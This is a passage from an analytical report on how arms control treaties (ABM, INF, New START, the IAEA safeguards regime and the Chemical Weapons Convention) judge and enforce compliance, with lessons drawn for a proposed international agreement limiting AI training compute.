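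In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, according to a press report of the time, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In January 1984 the Reagan administration said the radar was "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM Treaty, and a year later it dropped the words "almost certainly".

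Both governments knew where the radar was and which way it pointed, but they disagreed about its purpose. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, a use the parties had agreed to exempt, although it closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere. In an internal note from December 1986, Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty. His government kept denying this in public for almost three more years.

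Soviet officials in turn accused the United States over its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The accusation had some basis in the treaty's text, because neither place is on the edge of American territory. American officials replied that they were only modernising radars that had been there before 1972. The joint commission could not decide this question either, and the United States finished both projects.

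The Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* that a Soviet official had also offered to take the radar down if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Soviet government later transferred the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. One ambassador told the newspaper for *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* that Moscow was winning the contest for public opinion and "reducing the American position down to nonsense". Other governments had no part in the procedure, so their doubts had little effect.

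The accusation was more persuasive inside the United States. Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that prominent supporters of arms control called the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, including Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty, and Robert McNamara. Their judgement was more convincing than the administration's because they wanted to save the treaty and had little reason to help Reagan discredit Moscow.

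In August 1988, the U.S. government announced in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* that there could be no new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and that the United States might declare a material breach. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a new treaty. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that the radar would come down, and in October he told the Soviet parliament that building it had been an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Workers began to dismantle the radar in May 1990. The two countries signed the new strategic arms treaty, START, in 1991, and the ABM Treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

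The accusation restored compliance only after about seven years, and the prospect of a new treaty probably mattered more than the evidence. American officials seem to have been right that the Soviets had broken the treaty but wrong about why. They feared a nationwide missile defence, but Krepon cites two former Soviet experts who wrote that the defence ministry chose Krasnoyarsk because a legal site in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive to build on. A presumption like the one in Article II of the MIRI drafts would have required the Americans to treat an attempt to save money as proof of bad intent.

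### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the parties had planned, and after that each side depended on its own intelligence. The United States raised a concern with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. The State Department repeated its finding in every report until 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records.

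American officials did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. They said they had given Russia the coordinates of its tests and the names of the companies involved, but they published no flight data or satellite pictures of the tests. Russian officials at first claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant. Later they acknowledged the 9M729 but said it could fly only 480 kilometres.

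Nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it, and the treaty let countries test sea-based cruise missiles at any distance from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres and from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look lawful by itself. To show a violation, the Americans had to prove that both tests used the same missile, but the proof was in intelligence they would not release.

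The INF Treaty had a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either party asked. Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) reports that the United States called a meeting in 2016. The commission met that year and again in 2017 but settled nothing. In January 2019, Russia showed foreign officers a container for the 9M729 missile, but the United States and several of its allies stayed away. The display could not have established the missile's range.

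Russia made a counter-accusation here too. Within days of the American charge, Moscow complained about the Mk-41, a launcher that the United States was installing at a missile-defence site in Romania, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2019). American officials said that the version in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. But 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from an Mk-41 on land. The test did not prove that the launchers in Romania were illegal, but an inspection while the treaty was in force might have answered the question.

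NATO foreign ministers declared on 4 December 2018 that the 9M729 violated the treaty. The Dutch government said that its own intelligence confirmed this, which gives its statement some weight. But President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave, so by December the allies were also choosing whom to blame for the treaty's end. Governments outside the alliance were less convinced, or less willing to take sides. Later that month, the UN General Assembly rejected a Russian resolution supporting the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions.

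The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, and the Kremlin still denied the violation, as Dahlgren (2019) notes in *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty*. The accusation had led to the end of the treaty but had not restored compliance. Better evidence might not have changed the outcome. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned types, and some American officials wanted similar ones. Krepon suspects that Russian generals also wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given up. By 2019 neither side seemed to want to keep the treaty, whereas in the 1980s the government accused of cheating had wanted another agreement with its accuser.

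### New START without inspections

The parties stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, using a clause meant for exceptional cases. It complained that sanctions and closed airspace prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In November it called off a meeting of the joint commission, which showed that either side can prevent a discussion by staying away, another weakness of such bodies.

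The Arms Control Association reported that on 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress it could not certify Russia as compliant. NATO endorsed that finding three days later, in a statement reprinted alongside both governments' own in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The shared evidence was very strong because Russia had announced its refusal itself. Allies did not need to trust secret intelligence this time, and the only dispute was over whether Russia had an excuse.

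The State Department's finding against Russia covered inspections and meetings. The department also expressed concern about the limit of 1,550 warheads but did not allege a breach, and it thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Officials separated what they knew from what they could no longer check, which is harder when a government is looking for a reason to act.

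President Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February. Russia later said that a series of American actions, including support for Ukraine and the development of missile defences, together amounted to a material breach. It argued that these actions contradicted principles in the treaty's preamble. This argument was weak because a preamble describes aims and seldom creates duties. Russia also complained, more specifically, that the United States had removed launchers and bombers from the count without properly converting them. A neutral engineer might have been able to settle that complaint, but the treaty did not provide for one.

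The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and took countermeasures. It withheld its data in March 2023, and in June it stopped most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It told Russia in advance and offered to reverse these steps, much as the International Law Commission's articles require. The measures were proportionate, but they left Russia with less information about American forces, and neither side resumed inspections.

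Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits anyway, and for some time they apparently did. But in its report on 2024, the State Department could no longer say whether Russia had stayed within them all year. It thought Russia had been close to the warhead limit and might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. A few inspections could have reduced that uncertainty.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, the date both sides had accepted when they extended it in 2021. The American accusation had neither restored inspections nor ended the treaty early. But Trump cited violations when he explained why he wanted a different agreement, and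 his officials also insisted on including China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Putin, Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks should be lower, but an agreement of that kind sets no limit that anyone could check.

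### What rivals gain, and what other countries lack

When two rivals judge each other's compliance themselves, they gain flexibility as well as protecting their autonomy and intelligence sources. Each can overlook a small breach, or trade one complaint for another, without setting a precedent. A private commission also lets a government correct a mistake without admitting it in public.

The arrangement works best when each side can monitor the other well and retaliate in kind. Under New START, each country was the main target of the weapons it was counting, so it had a strong interest in counting them accurately. If the other side failed to provide data, it could withhold its own. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have some of these features, since both have large intelligence services and a lot of computing power.

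Other countries may have as much at stake as the two powers but far less influence. Russia's 9M729 missile threatened Europe, not the American mainland, but the European NATO allies had no seat on the commission that discussed it. Most of them had to decide whether to believe American intelligence, and Washington made the decision to leave the treaty. The problem would be wider with AI, because an uncontrolled system might harm countries that had nothing to do with building it. Their governments would not know what the two powers said in private, and could not object if, say, Washington agreed to ignore a Chinese training run in return for China's silence about an American one.

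The rivals would also need some of those countries to help cut off a violator's chip supply. Close allies might accept a finding based on secret evidence, as they did in December 2018, but the General Assembly vote that month suggests that others would abstain. The rivals could reduce this problem by giving the other parties their inspection reports, even if only the two of them decided whether a violation had occurred.

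### Counting missiles and measuring computation

A missile normally still exists after inspectors have counted it, whereas nobody can recount a training run once it has finished. An American inspector who miscounted a missile's warheads in March could return in September and perhaps find the same missile with the same warheads.

Bombers normally sat on their airfields with no nuclear weapons aboard, so a count of the warheads they carried would have been zero. New START's negotiators agreed to count every deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. A compute agreement could use a similar convention and assume that every chip trains a model at full speed all year. On that assumption, 16 H100s would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the MIRI drafts' limit for a training run, so a cluster that small could not break the limit within a year. But 10,000 H100s would count as about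 3 × 10²⁶ operations, some 300 times the limit, even if they were used all year only to answer customers' questions.

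## Iran's nuclear programme and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or "the Agency"), founded in 1957, employs its own inspectors, whereas New START's inspectors worked for the two governments that were judging each other. Its Board, made up of 35 governments, decides whether the inspectors' findings amount to a breach, and any breach then goes to the UN Security Council. MIRI's book treaty divides the work in a similar way. Iran has tested the IAEA's system harder than any other country. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing the country the next day.

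### From inspectors to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every party except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each also makes a safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material and the Agency checks the declaration. The Agency judges whether a state has kept that agreement, but nobody is responsible for judging whether it has kept its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

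Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute sets out the procedure:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and calls on the state to remedy it.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members of the Agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials it supplied. The Agency may also suspend the state's rights as a member.

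Only the Security Council can impose sanctions beyond these. The Board needs a simple majority of the members that vote for or against, so abstentions do not count and no member has a veto. The most advanced nuclear countries, including the United States, Russia and China, always have seats.

Safeguards agreements also allow a weaker finding. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the Board can find, without proving a violation, that the Agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. The Board may then report the matter to the Council but does not have to. An AI council might want a similar option for an owner who cannot account for some of its chips, because otherwise it would have to accuse the owner of something the inspectors cannot prove.

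### Intelligence from governments

The Agency has no spies, and before 1991 its inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the Gulf War. The Agency then became more willing to use intelligence from its members. In February 1993 the United States showed the Board satellite pictures of what looked like hidden waste stores at North Korea's main nuclear complex. North Korea refused to let inspectors see them, and in April the Board found it non-compliant. Members did not have to trust the American pictures completely, since they could judge the refusal for themselves.

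In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The United States later gave the Agency documents, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that seemed to describe work on a warhead. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it had to answer them without seeing them in full, because the governments that supplied them would not let the Agency hand over copies. The complaint was reasonable, since an accused party cannot easily disprove a document it has not seen in full.

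A later tip led to better evidence. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a building in Tehran, and that September Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the General Assembly about another secret store in the city's Turquzabad district. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran never convincingly explained. Israel, which had a stake in the outcome, had supplied the address, but the Agency gathered the evidence itself. This took time, and Iran had removed items from the site in 2018, before the inspectors arrived.

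Governments can also use inspections to gather intelligence. In the 1990s American agencies used the UN's inspection mission in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security services. Any government that admits inspectors to a data centre will remember this, particularly if its rivals are also giving those inspectors tips.

### The votes on Iran

In November 2003 Director General ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed its enrichment work for 18 years. The Board deplored this but did not find Iran in non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a referral to the Security Council might have ended the suspension. The Board made that finding only after Iran restarted part of its uranium work in August 2005.

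| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour |
| June 2025 | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| November 2025 | Demands information about bombed sites and enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
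| June 2026 | Recalls the 2025 finding and renews its demands | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

(Some rows add up to less than 35 because a few members could not vote. In September 2026 one member owed the Agency money, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.)

Article XII.C requires a report to the Council but sets no deadline. In 2005 the Board used this gap to delay the report for more than four months while diplomacy continued. Once Russia and China supported the report, the Council acted fairly quickly. In July 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment as a provisional measure under Article 40 of the UN Charter. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed sanctions under Article 41 alone. After the invasion of Iraq, Russia and China did not want any wording that another government could treat as permission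 for war.

### South Korea and Egypt

Iran has long argued that the Board treats it more harshly than Western allies. Two cases from the same period let us test this.

In August 2004 South Korea told the Agency that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. Inspectors also learned that South Korean scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. ElBaradei called the failure to report these experiments a matter of serious concern. In November the Board agreed with him, welcomed South Korea's cooperation and closed the discussion with a statement by its chair. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report the case to the Security Council.

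Egypt came before the Board in early 2005. It had failed to declare about 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound and three kilograms of uranium metal, as well as small experiments between 1990 and 2003. ElBaradei reported "repeated failures", and again the Board made no finding.

Both cases differ from Iran's. South Korea disclosed the work itself, though it had recently accepted a more intrusive inspection agreement that might have exposed it anyway. The quantities were tiny, and neither country was building a hidden enrichment plant. These differences affect how serious a breach is, but Article XII.C concerns whether one occurred.

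The Board had already recorded breaches without punishing anyone. In 1992 Romania's new government admitted that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and the Board reported this to the Security Council for information only. It did the same in March 2004 for Libya, which had just given up a secret weapons programme. It could have done the same for South Korea eight months later. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the Agency's safeguards department at the time, has since argued that the Board should have found both South Korea and Egypt non-compliant.

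The charge of uneven treatment is therefore partly right, because the Board was lenient towards the other two states. Iran's breaches were serious enough to justify the 2005 finding of non-compliance, but a friendlier state with smaller breaches could expect the Board to avoid that term. An AI agreement could reduce the temptation to avoid it by letting the common body record a minor breach, such as a late declaration of chips, without any automatic consequence.

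### What the Board found in June 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If enriched further, that could be enough for about ten weapons, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

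The finding of 12 June 2025, published in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns Iran's failure since 2019 to explain traces of older nuclear work. Inspectors had concluded that Iran did not declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that the sites were part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept unknown material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018. It had also not accounted for some uranium from metal-making experiments in the 1990s.

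Inspectors had not concluded that Iran was building a bomb. They could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden, and Rafael Grossi, now the Director General, said he could not give assurance that the programme was entirely peaceful. In the report the Board relied on, he also wrote that the Agency had no credible indications of a continuing secret programme like the earlier one. He was very worried about the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but Iran had declared it and inspectors were still measuring it.

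The Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate were non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, which are the two kinds of finding available to it. As in 2005, it postponed its report to the Security Council, and endorsed the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. The resolution passed with 19 votes out of 35, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it. Iran replied that it would open another enrichment plant.

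Early on 13 June Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman two days later, but the meeting never took place. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The next day Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the Agency, and the bill became law on 2 July.

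Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Grossi later told the Security Council that the Agency had to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. The attacks set the programme back by destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be working, but they also left nobody outside Iran able to say where the most dangerous material was. A state that bombs one suspicious data centre should likewise expect to lose the ability to monitor the declared ones.

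### Sanctions that return without a vote

The 2015 deal contained a way to restore the Council's sanctions that a friend of Iran could not veto, known as the snapback. Iran had negotiated with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, and the Western governments feared that Russia or China would block new sanctions if Iran cheated. The Council wrote the mechanism into Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously in July 2015. A participant that thought another had broken the deal would proceed as follows:

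1. It complains to the deal's joint commission. Talks there and between ministers, with an optional opinion from a three-member advisory board, take up to 35 days.
2. If still dissatisfied, it notifies the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
3. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
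4. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions come back into force when the 30 days end.

Russia could veto a resolution imposing sanctions on Iran, but under this procedure Iran's supporters had to pass a resolution to stop the sanctions, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. Because the text uses the word "believes", one participant could decide alone that Iran had broken the agreement, without a finding by the Agency's Board or the Council. Every UN member then had a legal duty to apply the sanctions.

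Iran accepted this partly because the clause would expire. Resolution 2231, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, set all its provisions to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day.

The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Security Council on 20 August 2020, more than two years after President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal. Pompeo argued that Resolution 2231 listed the United States as a participant and that nothing in it removed a state from the list for leaving. Thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members said in writing or in debate that they disagreed, though their reasons varied.

 

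The Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, declined to put a resolution to the vote, and the Secretary-General took no steps to restore the sanctions. The United States declared them back in force on 19 September. Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Iran said the notification had no legal effect. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the claim.

Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay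 failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

This time UN officials treated the sanctions as restored, but Iran, Russia and China refused to. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal and skipped the steps for settling disputes. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that in June 2026 they repeated that the snapback had no legal validity. They also hold that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, which removed the subject from the Council's agenda. Their case is weaker than the one against Pompeo, because the Europeans were still participants and notified the Council in time. But Russia and China are among Iran's main partners, and sanctions they do not recognise will leave large gaps.

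The reversed veto also applied only to the return of the sanctions. The restored resolutions provided for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, and its mandate needed renewing by 26 September 2026. Eleven Security Council members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports. The panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea had also ended after a veto blocked its renewal.

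An AI agreement could use a snapback if it began by lifting existing restrictions, such as controls on chip exports, in return for limits on training. Any participant could then restore the restrictions. The drafters would have to state whether a party keeps that right after leaving the agreement. They would also have to protect the monitors as well as the penalties, and accept that one mistaken or dishonest participant could end the bargain for everyone.

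### Fifteen months from finding to report

Inspectors returned to Iran's undamaged Bushehr power station in August 2025. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the Agency agreed on steps towards inspecting the bombed sites, but Iran said the snapback had voided the agreement. On 20 November the Board voted to demand information about the sites and the enriched uranium (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, 2025). Iran then formally cancelled the Cairo agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). A board can therefore lose access by pressing an accused party harder.

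A new war between Iran and its two adversaries began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes on nuclear facilities. Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026) reports that in June Grossi expected inspections to resume under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran. But Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant access, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

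The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, acknowledges that reporting was mandatory and that the Board had put it off at successive meetings to give Iran time. The delay won no concessions, and it shows that governments can easily turn a legal duty into a bargaining tool when a treaty sets no deadline.

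The report imposes no sanctions, and the Council is unlikely to add any. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". But Russia and China could not keep the subject off the agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They voted against discussing it at a meeting on 27 October and lost by eleven votes to two.

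Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argues that the attacks caused the failures the Board blames on Iran, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That cannot explain the 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct before the attacks. It is a stronger defence against the later complaints about access, but Grossi says Iran has also withheld information about, and access to, facilities that were not attacked. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

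Iran's objection to who is accusing it is stronger. The United States bombed the sites and then helped to draft the resolutions demanding that Iran open them. The June 2026 text, in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), does not mention the attacks. No rule requires a Board member to abstain on a matter in which it has used force. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's November meeting. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

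### Whether the finding affected the attacks

The Agency's procedure may have restrained national action for many years. For most of two decades, Israeli and American leaders threatened to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, but neither country did so openly until 2025. Between 2006 and 2015 they could press Iran through the Council instead, and inspectors could show them how much uranium it had. The restraint was incomplete, since sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and killings of its scientists went on in those years. Governments also had other reasons to hold back. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and President George W. Bush later wrote that this judgement had tied his hands.

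By June 2025 whatever restraint remained was gone. The Board had delayed its report and backed negotiations, and Israel attacked within a day.

In a letter to Board members in June 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked whether the Agency was again giving political cover to hostile acts. The timing of Israel's attack does look bad, and Israel did use the Agency's work. When Netanyahu announced the attack, he said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, which matches Grossi's stockpile report of two weeks earlier. But that figure came from routine inspections and would have been available without any finding.

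The evidence that the finding made little difference is stronger. Netanyahu said that in November 2024 he had ordered preparations for a strike, which he first planned for April 2025. Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and he pointed out on 13 June that it was day 61. In March his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When reporters reminded him of this in June, he said he did not care what she had said. Since Trump disregarded his own intelligence agencies, he was unlikely to be waiting for the Board's vote. The war of February 2026 also began more than three months after the Board's latest resolution, which makes it hard to see these votes as a trigger.

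The finding probably did not cause the attacks, though it may have made them easier to defend to other governments. The Board could have limited that use of its decision by stating that the decision did not authorise force, much as the Council did in 2006 by citing only Article 41. Such a statement would almost certainly not have stopped Israel, but the Board would have lost nothing by including it, and Araghchi would have found it harder to tell other members that the inspectors were working for the attackers.

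## Chemical weapons and nuclear tests, where inspectors report and states decide

When the IAEA's Board finds a breach, it acts for every member of the Agency. Two other weapons treaties also have strong expert staffs but differ in who judges a breach. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention vote together on whether one of them has cheated. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which has never entered into force, every government receives the same data about a suspicious event and decides for itself what happened. Accusations against Syria tested the Chemical Weapons Convention's arrangement for a decade, and an American accusation against China tested the CTBT's in February 2026.

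### Inspectors, Council and Conference

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, which act through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, who check declarations, visit factories and take samples. The Executive Council, 41 governments serving two-year terms, considers doubts about compliance and can ask a state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, the Council can recommend that the Conference, in which every party has a vote, suspend some of the state's rights. The Conference can also recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and either body can take a grave case to the United Nations.

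No state has a veto. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it needs two-thirds of those voting for or against, so abstentions do not count.

American negotiators did not want these bodies to reach verdicts. In a footnote to their 1984 draft treaty, they asked that members never vote on whether a party was complying. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, found the same wording in every later negotiating text until just before the final draft. The finished Convention contains no such restriction and tasks the Conference with reviewing compliance. The United States still maintained that members could discuss a case but that the final decision rested with each state.

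Dorn and Scott expected the Council and the Conference to decide such cases anyway, and other states to treat their decisions as authoritative. Congress was less willing to rely on a common body. A law it passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection in the United States that might threaten national security, although the Convention has no such exception.

### An inspection that only a large majority can stop

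Any party may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The Council has 12 hours to block it, which requires three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. If the Council doesn't block the inspection, it goes ahead. The MIRI drafts reverse this rule by requiring the council's approval for an inspection.

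The host may keep the inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, though they can monitor vehicles leaving the site during that time. It may also use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment or logging off computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to change these measures, because logging off the computers in a data centre would hide what the inspectors came to examine.

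No party has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. The United States has reported since 2018 that Russia and Iran are breaking the Convention, but it has not used this procedure against either. One likely reason is that if inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and the accused party's denials would be more credible. The Council can also consider making an accuser that abused the procedure pay towards the inspection. The four and a half days before inspectors must be let in may be long enough to clean a small laboratory. The choice of site may reveal what the accuser's spies know, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. The first request will also seem more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

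An AI agreement could reduce the last problem by requiring a few random, short-notice visits to each large party every year. A visit would then seem less like an accusation, and a government with a real suspicion could use one of its requests without starting a crisis.

### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after the sarin attack on Ghouta, while the United States was threatening to bomb it. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Reports of chlorine attacks followed within months. The OPCW arranged with the Syrian government to send a Fact-Finding Mission instead of using a challenge inspection. The mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who.

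In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to fill that gap by creating a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Its investigators eventually blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. The deadliest was a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The United States held the Syrian government responsible and fired 59 cruise missiles at one of its airbases three days later. The investigators reached the same conclusion on 26 October, more than six months after the American strike.

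By then Russia had already vetoed an extension of their mandate, arguing that members should read the report before deciding. After the report came out, Russia vetoed two more extensions. The second, on 17 November, would have kept the investigators at work for just 30 more days. Twelve members supported it, Russia and Bolivia opposed it, and China abstained. The joint investigation ended that night.

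Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW's Conference, where Russia had no veto. At a special session in June 2018, members voted by 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, China, Iran and India were among those who voted against. In November members voted by 99 to 27 for a budget that included this work.

The secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. The team's coordinator, Santiago Oñate, stressed that the team had no authority to make a final finding on whether Syria had broken the Convention, and that this was for governments to decide.

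In July 2020 the Executive Council condemned the attacks and gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the places where it had made those used at Ltamenah. The vote was 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, and the decision would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, a penalty no party had received before.

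### Russia's objections

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility for such attacks, and that letting the secretariat do so required an amendment to the Convention. The argument had some basis, because no article expressly provides for a permanent team to do this. But the Convention already required inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything they learned about where the weapon came from. The Conference also has broad authority to promote the Convention's purpose, and it left governments to decide on compliance. Russia's appeal to the Security Council was also hard to accept as sincere, because Russia's own vetoes had just ended the Council's investigation.

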